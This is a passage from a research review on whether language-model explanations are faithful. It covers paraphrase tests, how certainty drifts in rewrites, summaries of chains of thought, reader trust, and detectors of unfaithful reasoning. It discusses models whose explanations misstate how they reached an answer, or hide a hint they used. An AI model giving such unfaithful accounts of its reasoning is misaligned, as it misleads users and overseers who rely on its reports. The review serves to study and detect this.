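| Most words in common with the question and answer | 1.6% | 70.8% |
| Most words in common, and best logical fit as judged by the model | 1.2% | 61.2% |

Good reasoning should have a low figure in the middle column and a high one in the last. A model that almost never changes its answer would do well on paraphrases and badly on mistakes, while an erratic model would do badly on paraphrases and well on mistakes. Yeo and colleagues saw signs of erratic behavior when they asked the model to revise its own work repeatedly. Its accuracy was poor, but it scored well on inserted mistakes, apparently because it was more likely to change its answer anyway.

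The flip rates for paraphrases are probably too low. The team kept a paraphrase only if the answer stayed the same, and an inserted mistake only if the answer changed. They did this to catch faulty edits, but the filter also removed the cases that a robustness test should find. GPT-3.5 seems to have made this check itself, which would explain why any flips remained.

### Rewording a description of a model's insides

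The tests so far judge a rewording by the model's answer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where researchers can compare an explanation with a measurement taken inside the model.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that breaks these numbers into thousands of features, each active on only a small share of text. One feature might be active mainly on algebra, and another on mentions of disease. Researchers show a language model the ten passages on which a feature was most active and ask it to describe in a sentence or two what the feature responds to. A scoring model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the researchers compare these predictions with its real activity.

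This works much like simulatability, except that the observer predicts the activity of one feature inside a model instead of the model's answers. It suits a study of rewording because rewording a feature's description does not change the feature.

The team studied about 260 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash described each feature, paraphrased the description three times, and scored all four versions on the same passages. The versions were close by the usual measure, with an average cosine similarity between their embeddings of 0.942 for Pythia and 0.949 for Apertus, where 1 is the maximum.

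To see how much the scores moved, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when its description is reworded. If rewording makes no difference, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1. If the ICC is close to 0, differences between scores come almost entirely from the wording of the descriptions, not from the features. The paper treats an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor.

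| Score | What the scoring model does | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature responds to a passage | 0.860 | 0.930 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages on which the feature is active | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | 0.650 | 0.849 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the words marked in a passage fit the description | 0.240 | 0.267 |

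Simulation and detection scores were fairly reliable when explanations were reworded, but fuzzing scores were not. Rewording also changed which features scored in the top ten, a list researchers might use to choose features for further study. For Pythia, the overlaps reported by van der Ben and colleagues imply that top-ten lists based on different wordings shared about nine features for detection, seven for simulation and three for fuzzing.

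Rewording helped some descriptions and harmed others, but these changes largely cancelled out, so it caused no consistent loss in the average simulation score. Pythia's average fell slightly, from 0.670 for the original descriptions to between 0.634 and 0.649 for the paraphrases. Apertus's was 0.492 for the originals and between 0.482 and 0.501 for the paraphrases.

### Did the description get worse, or only its score?

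A score could change because a paraphrase altered the meaning, because the scoring model is sensitive to wording, or because its judgements vary between runs.

High cosine similarity doesn't rule out a change of meaning, because even very different descriptions can score highly. When van der Ben and colleagues drew example passages from different collections of text, one Apertus feature received four descriptions, including "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" and one about assembly language. The average similarity among the four was 0.836. The paraphrases were much closer, at 0.945, but a changed qualifier could easily go unnoticed.

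Changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the movement in fuzzing scores. The scoring model used the same paraphrases for all four scores, so a description that had lost much of its content should usually have done worse on simulation and detection too. The exception would be a loss that changes only which exact words the description covers, because fuzzing depends on those words more than the other scores do.

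The researchers conclude that fuzzing scores depend on a description's surface wording instead of its meaning, but random variation could also explain the low ICC. Average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing would give 0.5. If few descriptions do much better than guessing, there are few real differences between features to measure, and a little randomness is enough to lower the ICC. Each version received only one score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from variation that would occur anyway. Scoring an unchanged description several times would help separate the two.

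In a separate experiment, scores varied widely even though the descriptions hardly changed. The researchers drew five samples of passages for one Pythia feature and obtained five descriptions of algebraic equations and variables, three of them identically worded. The descriptions' simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this spread to the passages used for scoring. That can't explain why scores differed between paraphrases, which were all scored on the same passages, but it does show that a score depends on the test as well as the description.

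The researchers acknowledge that using Gemini Flash both to write and to score the paraphrases might also have made the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459. The other three ICCs changed by less than 0.1, and fuzzing remained the least reliable.

### How often does a rewrite change certainty?

The scores for feature descriptions depend on what a description covers, and they may not change if "may" disappears. Belem and colleagues measured that kind of loss directly. If *c* is how much certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then for each rewrite:

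*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

Certainty distortion = share of rewrites for which *δ* ≠ 0

Suppose that out of 100 rewrites, 30 raise the certainty, 15 lower it and 55 preserve it. The certainty distortion is 45%, and increases are twice as common as decreases. Averaging *δ* instead would let the increases and decreases partly cancel.

The team compared the two texts directly rather than scoring each one separately. They gave GPT-5.4-mini both texts, without labelling the original, and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty. The model could answer that one text was clearly or slightly more certain, or that there was no clear difference. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the team counted the pair as a tie if it picked a different text each time. Both slight and clear differences count as distortion, so the rates include many changes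 that readers might barely notice.

To validate this LLM judge, the researchers collected ratings of 240 pairs of texts from 129 people. The raters agreed only weakly with each other, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore at least as good a judge of certainty as one person, but one person isn't very reliable, so the results are better evidence of broad patterns than of exact percentages.

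Five models from different developers paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. The table shows certainty distortion for each task.

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | Radiology sentence, paraphrased | Radiology sentence, simplified |
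|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Journalistic style explains part of the result for news. Claude and Gemini tended to drop hedges and use stronger verbs, such as "discovered". But when the researchers applied the same judge to human-written news texts about the same findings, it found distortion in only 23.9%. The comparison is rough because those writers had different information and goals. Journalistic style can't explain the results for plain paraphrasing, where every model changed the certainty of more than a third of the scientific findings.

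Larger models still introduced distortions, and not always less often than smaller ones. On news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-nano. On paraphrased radiology sentences, Opus's rate of 27.4% was almost the same as Haiku's 29.1%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate on that task, 11.1%, but it was also the judge. An older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so the result probably wasn't just due to the judge's bias towards its own output.

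### Why certainty usually goes up

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it in medicine, but was roughly balanced in science. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced in science, but lowered certainty more often than it raised it in medicine.

Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences, because a mostly tentative set of sources would be expected to show more increases in certainty than decreases. A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become doubtful. Among scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative ones. The models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini also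 raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already confident.

Randomness in the models' choice of words doesn't explain the increases either. The researchers repeated the experiment with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next word. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. This suggests that a model's most probable rewrite often omits the hedge.

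Prompt instructions reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. For the scientific tasks, the team added three instructions asking models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the certainty of the original. The average share of distorted rewrites fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but both are still distortions.

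### Rewriting the same text again and again

A text may go through several rewrites before anyone reads it. A model's explanation might become a summary, then a letter, then a simpler version of the letter. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

In science, most of the distortion appeared in the first paraphrase, while in medicine it kept increasing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For most of the models, the share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed below 15% throughout, so the additional changes mainly raised certainty.

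If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, about 67% of the sentences would be affected after five paraphrases. The observed figure was lower, which suggests that some sentences are much more likely to be affected than others. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of certainty or doubt per word as the scientific ones, so later paraphrases had more to remove. The researchers suggest this may explain the difference between the two subjects but haven't shown that it does.

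Facts can disappear in the same way. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mostly studied translation, with models translating English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news story, slabs fell from a lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000, and the lorry driver was fined. In the version produced after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. Each version was readable, but a reader couldn't tell from the last one that the original story involved a lorry.

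Translating the texts through French, German or Dutch caused much less factual loss than translating them through Thai. In the hardest test, the texts were translated through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round. After ten rounds, only about 5% of their individual statements still matched the original.

The team also tested rephrasing in English, which is closer to rewording an explanation, but used only 30 news articles. The models had to preserve the full meaning. Their wording quickly drifted from the original, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. The decline was steepest when three different models took part.

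The measure of factual accuracy breaks each rewrite into separate statements and checks them against the original, so it detects false additions better than omissions. A rewrite that kept one true sentence and deleted everything else could score perfectly. This is a serious gap for explanations, because leaving out the main reason can mislead a reader as much as inventing one.

Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter prompts and a lower temperature both preserved more facts. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. In translations through French at a temperature close to zero, the texts lost a little in the first two rounds and almost nothing afterwards. At a temperature of 1, they kept getting worse.

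This can be true even though removing randomness made distortions of certainty more common. Sampling an unlikely word can introduce a factual error, such as "bus" for "lorry", and a low temperature prevents many such errors. But if the model's most probable rewrite omits "may", a low temperature makes the omission more consistent. A clinic that set the temperature to zero might therefore protect the facts in a report but lose more of its expressions of uncertainty.

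The models in the translation study had 7 to 9 billion parameters and are now old, so the exact rates of loss probably don't apply to current systems. Few explanations go through 100 rewrites, so the first few rounds matter most in practice. The newer models that Belem and colleagues tested still distorted certainty in those early rounds.

### Would a self-explanation lose as much?

Belem and colleagues rewrote scientific and medical sentences, not models' explanations of their own answers, so their percentages can't be applied directly to those explanations. Models may well drop hedges from explanations too, because the task is similar. A model that turns "possibly explained by lung disease" into a plain diagnosis could also turn "cholesterol may have raised the rating" into "cholesterol raised the rating".

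The rate for explanations could be lower or higher. The researchers suggest that models distort scientific findings more because their training data contained similar general claims, whereas a radiology sentence describes one patient who is not in that data. An explanation of one rating also describes a single new case, but it draws on familiar general claims too, such as "cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease." The researchers' suggestion is uncertain, because when they measured how strongly models agreed with the scientific findings, they found no meaningful link between agreement and distortion.

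An explanation can also lose more than its level of certainty. In the invented letter about the 74-year-old patient, the loss of "almost entirely" and "slightly" misled the reader more than the loss of "may", but a judge that compares only certainty could miss it.

A more direct test would measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) for both the original explanation and the rewrite. Suppose observers predict 70% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 79% with the original and 73% with the rewrite. The NSG would fall from 30% to 10%, a loss of two-thirds of the original's value to those observers. Hong and Roth found that a smooth rewrite helped an observer less than a stiff template did, which suggests that such losses occur but doesn't show how common they are.

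### Summaries of a model's reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered reasoning models that show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. Like any rewrite, such a summary may misrepresent its source or repeat its faults.

None of the studies in this section compares summaries of a chain of thought with the original. The closest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who also tested rewrites of whole documents, including summaries. For 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts, and they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the researchers did not validate the longer comparisons against human ratings in the same way. Chains of thought also differ from abstracts in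 that they often include doubts about an answer and returns to earlier steps, and a short summary could easily give the final answer without those doubts.

The paraphrase test by Lanham and colleagues wouldn't detect information lost in a summary. If the model answers from its full chain of thought and only the user receives the summary, a poor summary doesn't affect the answer.

Summaries also complicate hint tests. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a Stanford professor favours option B and then chooses B, but the summary includes only the arguments for B. A researcher who saw only the summary would wrongly count the model as having hidden the hint. The researcher would need both texts to find out where the omission occurred. Someone with only the summary could still use it to predict the model's answers to similar questions and test those predictions, but a wrong prediction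 wouldn't show whether the reasoning or the summary was at fault.

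## Why do fluent explanations mislead readers?

Someone who receives a summary or a letter usually can't see the original explanation or test the model that wrote it, so they may judge the explanation's reliability by how well the text reads. This works only if unreliable explanations tend to read worse than reliable ones.

### When is fluency evidence of faithfulness?

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 explanations from a model, 800 faithful and 200 unfaithful. Of these, 98% of the faithful ones (784) and 97% of the unfaithful ones (194) are fluent. If a doctor picks a fluent explanation at random, the chance that it is faithful is 784 out of 978, or 80.2%. The chance for any explanation picked at random is 80%, so the doctor learns almost nothing about faithfulness from fluency.

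Now suppose that only 90% of the faithful explanations and 40% of the unfaithful ones are fluent. Then 720 faithful explanations and 80 unfaithful ones are fluent, so a fluent explanation has a 90% chance of being faithful. Awkward writing would also be a useful warning, because only 80 of the 200 awkward explanations would be faithful.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

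odds of faithful, given fluent = odds of faithful × *P*(fluent | faithful) / *P*(fluent | unfaithful)

The odds start at 4 to 1 in both cases. In the first, the ratio of the two percentages is 98/97, or about 1.01, which barely changes the odds. In the second, the ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, which raises the odds to 9 to 1.

Language models are probably almost as fluent when their explanations are unfaithful as when they are faithful, because the same program writes both and its training has made it good at writing whatever the content. Fluency may be a better sign of faithfulness in people, since someone who doesn't know why a machine broke down will often hesitate or get muddled when explaining it. Trusting fluent explanations could therefore work tolerably well with colleagues but fail with language models.

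Rewriting can remove whatever value fluency has as a cue. If a clinic has a second model polish every explanation, the awkward ones become fluent too, and the ratio moves towards 1.

Polishing can also remove information. In Hong and Roth's comparison, the stiff template improved an LLM's predictions of a model's other answers by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while GPT-4o-mini's smooth rewrite of the same evidence improved them by only about 2 points. No people took part, and the instruction to GPT-4o-mini to be concise may account for more of the gap than the smoother style does. Still, a reader who preferred the better-written version would have chosen the less informative one.

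### Easy to read, easy to believe

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Repeating a statement has a similar effect, which many later experiments have reproduced.

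Making explanations harder to read is unlikely to make readers more careful. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read font helped people avoid the tempting wrong answers to trick questions, supposedly by making them think harder. Meyer and colleagues pooled many attempts to repeat this result in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) and found essentially no benefit.

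People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Other researchers have found the same drop for different subjects, including government policies. Later replications did not support a further claim that explaining a policy makes people's views on it more moderate.

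None of these experiments involved language models, and legible lettering is not the same as smooth prose. But they suggest why readers might finish an explanation feeling that they understand the model. Adapting Rozenblit and Keil's method, a doctor could check that feeling by trying to say what change in the patient's record would lower the rating.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Readers overestimated accuracy less when the wording reflected the model's confidence. A rewrite that changes "may" to "is" removes that information about confidence.

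### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with people who couldn't easily check the answers. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

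The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the fact. One group got a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the other got a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

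| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

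The last column shows what the researchers call false trust. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase it, persuading people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support these conclusions. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to people's limited knowledge. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was as wide with full traces as with two-sided explanations.

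Traces produced that gap by making people accept more right answers, without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. Two-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers by less but also reduced acceptance of wrong ones. That difference would matter to a clinic where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

However, each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is well within that margin. The rise in right answers accepted with traces, from 60.4% to 75.0%, is just outside it.

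In the paper's example of a two-sided explanation, the answer to a calculus problem was right. The case against it mostly listed slips someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but showed none in this solution. Such objections could apply to almost any answer, so they may make readers warier without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

People who said they immediately knew the answer judged best with no explanation (80.0% correct) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%), though there were probably few such cases. People who said they couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the full trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%).

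False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong, which the researchers set at 50%. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 95% of the time, only about 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong, whether or not they saw a trace. However, people might be less alert with such a model.

### Feeling helped

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts, which show how reliable that sense of understanding was.

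| Explanation | Felt helped, answer right | Felt helped, answer wrong | Chance the answer was right if people felt helped | Answers accepted if people felt helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 55% | 87% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 52% | 77% |
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 51% | 69% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 53% | 60% |

The one-sided explanations come close to the invented case of 98% and 97%. People found them helpful about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, so feeling helped was almost useless for judging the answer. That feeling was slightly more useful with traces, but people relied on it far too heavily. When they felt that a trace had helped, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and it was right 55% of the time.

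The table doesn't prove that people accepted answers because they found the explanations helpful. They may have had other reasons, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may be more likely to call its explanation helpful. But the table does show that asking readers whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out whether it improved their judgement.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

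A reader who knows a problem well enough to catch wrong answers may still accept an unfaithful explanation, because the explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer even when the answer is right.

Expertise may also help readers more with spotting flawed reasoning than with spotting a false account of how a model reached its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a layperson finds convincing because of its technical terms. But the letter that attributes the rating to a patient's age and cholesterol contains no medical error, so a cardiologist could read it closely without noticing that its claim about the rating is wrong.

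Most research on trust in explanations tests the first kind of failure. Palod and colleagues describe one study that came closer to testing the second, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) by Sharma and colleagues. When people saw responses one at a time, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. They might have been able to tell the two apart if asked to, but readers in ordinary use also see one response at a time, without being asked to judge whether its explanation is faithful.

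The false-trust experiment also provides some indirect evidence. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. It was given only the problem and the answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. Yet in 83.0% of cases, people said these explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This was the highest rate for any type of explanation, compared with 56.5% for R1's own traces.

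This is an imperfect test of whether people notice unfaithfulness. Another model's explanation can match the method by chance, especially for a calculus problem with one standard solution. Traces are also long and repetitive, which could make them less helpful even where they are accurate. The question also called the text "the AI reasoning", which gave people little reason to doubt it. Still, the texts that people found most illuminating about the model's reasoning came from a different model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers can sense faithfulness.

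A direct test would use explanations that researchers had already checked for faithfulness, for example by changing one feature of the input at a time. Readers would see either an explanation that matched the results or an equally fluent one that didn't, and say whether it described how the model had reached its rating. If they did no better than chance, the researchers could show them both versions side by side to see whether comparing them helps.

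Readers may be able to spot some wrong answers by looking for inconsistencies in the explanation. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. A rewrite that removes an inconsistency would also remove that warning.

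### Do explanations help people predict a model?

If an unfaithful explanation leads people to expect the wrong behaviour, their predictions should be less accurate even if they never notice the fault. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested predictions by both people and language models. They used explanations by GPT-4 and yes-or-no questions that take some implicit reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without the robot's explanation and then with it. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

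With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. There were about 700 predictions in each condition, so the gain amounts to roughly 14 more correct predictions and could easily be chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time.

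The results behind the average vary. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up question added a relevant fact, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written the question. Each figure comes from 100 predictions, so the differences are only suggestive.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made their predictions, and these notes show more clearly when explanations help. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils. The answer to the follow-up question depended on whether pupils are guaranteed lunch, so the volunteer could apply the explanation directly. In another, the explanation of whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 relied on the phrase "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, so the volunteer had to guess.

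Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. After reading that a mail carrier's job was less dangerous than some others, one volunteer reasoned that the model would answer that police officers were in danger. The comparison was plausible, but it didn't determine the model's next answer. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations improve predictions by both people and language models, but the evidence for people is thin. The LLM judges in the same study gained about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, so an explanation can contain information that human readers fail to use. A lack of benefit to people is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Hong and Roth also say their results don't establish whether GPT-4's explanations were faithful.

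### When explanations improve people's answers

In *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), explanations helped people considerably. The study tests how well language models can estimate whether one member of a network trusts another, given a diagram of who trusts whom. Twenty volunteers with basic mathematical knowledge but no familiarity with the topic answered 12 such questions, each once with a language model's explanation and once without. The researchers removed the model's final answer from each explanation so that the volunteers would read it carefully.

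Explanations increased accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. Confidence was rated on a scale from 1 to 4, so that increase must be relative to the starting level, and the accuracy increase probably is too. If so, someone who got half the questions right without explanations would get about 64% right with them.

Seeing each question twice may have helped, depending on the order. The explanations could also have taught the volunteers a method they didn't know, such as that trust passed along a chain of people is only as strong as its weakest link. Or the volunteers may have used the reasoning to work out the model's answer, which the researchers had removed. The three models got about two-thirds of these questions right in the main experiment, so following them would help anyone who scored lower.

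None of this requires the explanation to be faithful. A textbook solution to the same question would teach the same method without describing any model's decision process. The result also conflicts less with the false-trust experiment than it first seems to, because people in that experiment also judged more answers correctly with every type of explanation than with none, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The averages in *LLM4Trust* don't show how people did on the questions where the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

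### Should usefulness be the test?

If explanations can help people without being faithful, usefulness may be the better standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that researchers should also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. One reason it gives is that the most faithful technical explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to understand, and a language model can put them into plain words. The model can also set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide.

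The paper says that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and recommends checking any plain-language version for distortions before people see it. Yet it also suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the need for faithfulness depends on what the reader will do with the explanation.

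The rule against acting on unfaithful explanations is too strict for a doctor who is deciding on treatment. The doctor can read the statement in the patient's letter that "age and cholesterol put them at risk" as a medical argument and check it against medical knowledge. The letter may usefully prompt the doctor to treat the cholesterol, even if the model relied on something else.

Other readers need to know how the model produces the rating. Suppose an insurer uses the rating to set premiums, and the patient lowers their cholesterol to bring the premium down. The patient may be healthier, but the letter is wrong about the model, so the rating stays high.

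The usefulness of an explanation should therefore be tested against a stated purpose. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, which is better than relying on their opinions. It also suggests having non-experts assess the quality and usefulness of explanations, but the ratings in the false-trust experiment are a reason not to give such assessments much weight.

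An unfaithful explanation can score well even in a well-run experiment on decisions. For example, a model's misleading letter about a patient might score well if researchers asked only whether doctors who read it chose suitable treatment. To test whether the letter was faithful, researchers would have to ask the doctors what the model would say if the patient's cholesterol fell.

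## Can automatic checks detect an unfaithful explanation?

A clinic that sends out thousands of letters can't ask doctors to predict the model's next answer after reading each one, so it would need an automatic check that can tell whether a particular letter is faithful. Most of the measures described so far estimate how faithful a model's explanations are on average. If 80% are faithful, the clinic should expect about 200 misleading letters in every 1,000, but it can't tell from the average which letters those are.

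Changing the patient's record and asking the model for a new rating can test a single explanation, but it takes several extra runs per patient, and someone has to choose edits relevant to the explanation's claims. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of unfaithfulness that are easier to check, and compared them with the judgments of people who read the same explanations.

### Where the labels come from

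Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench to test whether automatic checks can detect unfaithful explanations. They collected chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two specialists first labelled every chain separately, recording their confidence, their reasons for considering a chain unfaithful and the steps at fault. After discussion, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 to 0.97 out of 1, depending on the subject.

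The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a missing step, found in 24% of the unfaithful chains. The second most common, at 20%, was a focus on reasons for the chosen answer that neglected the alternatives. These are sensible warning signs, but a model could carry out a step internally without writing it down.

One of the benchmark's labels is debatable. Asked what the word "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because they thought it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. But a Greek origin is a good reason to think that a word isn't an abbreviation, so the conclusion is arguably consistent with that reasoning.

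### Eleven detectors

Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful chains. Five change the reasoning or the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Two track the probabilities the model assigns to words as it reasons. Two use an LLM judge, one to look for errors in each step and the other to assess the faithfulness of the whole chain. The last two, random guessing and a fluency score for the text, are baselines.

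They mainly report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge that assessed whole chains had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, with scores from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100. The fluency score beat random guessing in only four of eight comparisons, which fits the view that fluency is a poor indicator of faithfulness.

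The paraphrase detector scored between 20.0 and 51.7. Shen and colleagues describe its rewordings as ones that may invert or distort the meaning, whereas paraphrases in the test by Lanham and colleagues should keep it. When a rewording reverses the meaning, an unchanged answer is suspicious, rather than a changed one as in the original test. The low scores therefore don't show how well the original test would detect unfaithful chains.

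The evidence is mixed on whether unfaithfulness is harder to detect in stronger models. Shen and colleagues conclude that it is, because F1 was often lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful chains are rarer. On algebra, random guessing scored an F1 of 37.4 on Llama's chains and 10.1 on GPT-4o-mini's. On logic questions, the judge's F1 was lower for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama, but its chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was higher (0.59 compared with 0.46).

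The judges also had an advantage because the annotators decided by reading the text, and the benchmark's prompt for judging faithfulness describes the patterns they looked for. A high score therefore shows mainly that a language model can apply these criteria much as people do.

### A detector that only spots wrong answers

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 explanations, 600 for right answers and 400 for wrong ones. Sixty of the explanations for right answers and 240 of those for wrong answers are unfaithful. A detector flags every explanation for a wrong answer and no others.

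| Explanations | Unfaithful ones flagged | Faithful ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |
| With right answers | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 of 540 (0%) |
| With wrong answers | 240 of 240 (100%) | 160 of 160 (100%) |

The detector flags every explanation with a wrong answer and none with a right answer, so it doesn't help anyone tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones within either group. It seems useful when the groups are combined because it catches most of the unfaithful explanations with fairly few false alarms.

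A real detector wouldn't have the correct answers, but it could detect signs that tend to accompany mistakes, such as low confidence or a long, unfocused chain of thought.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

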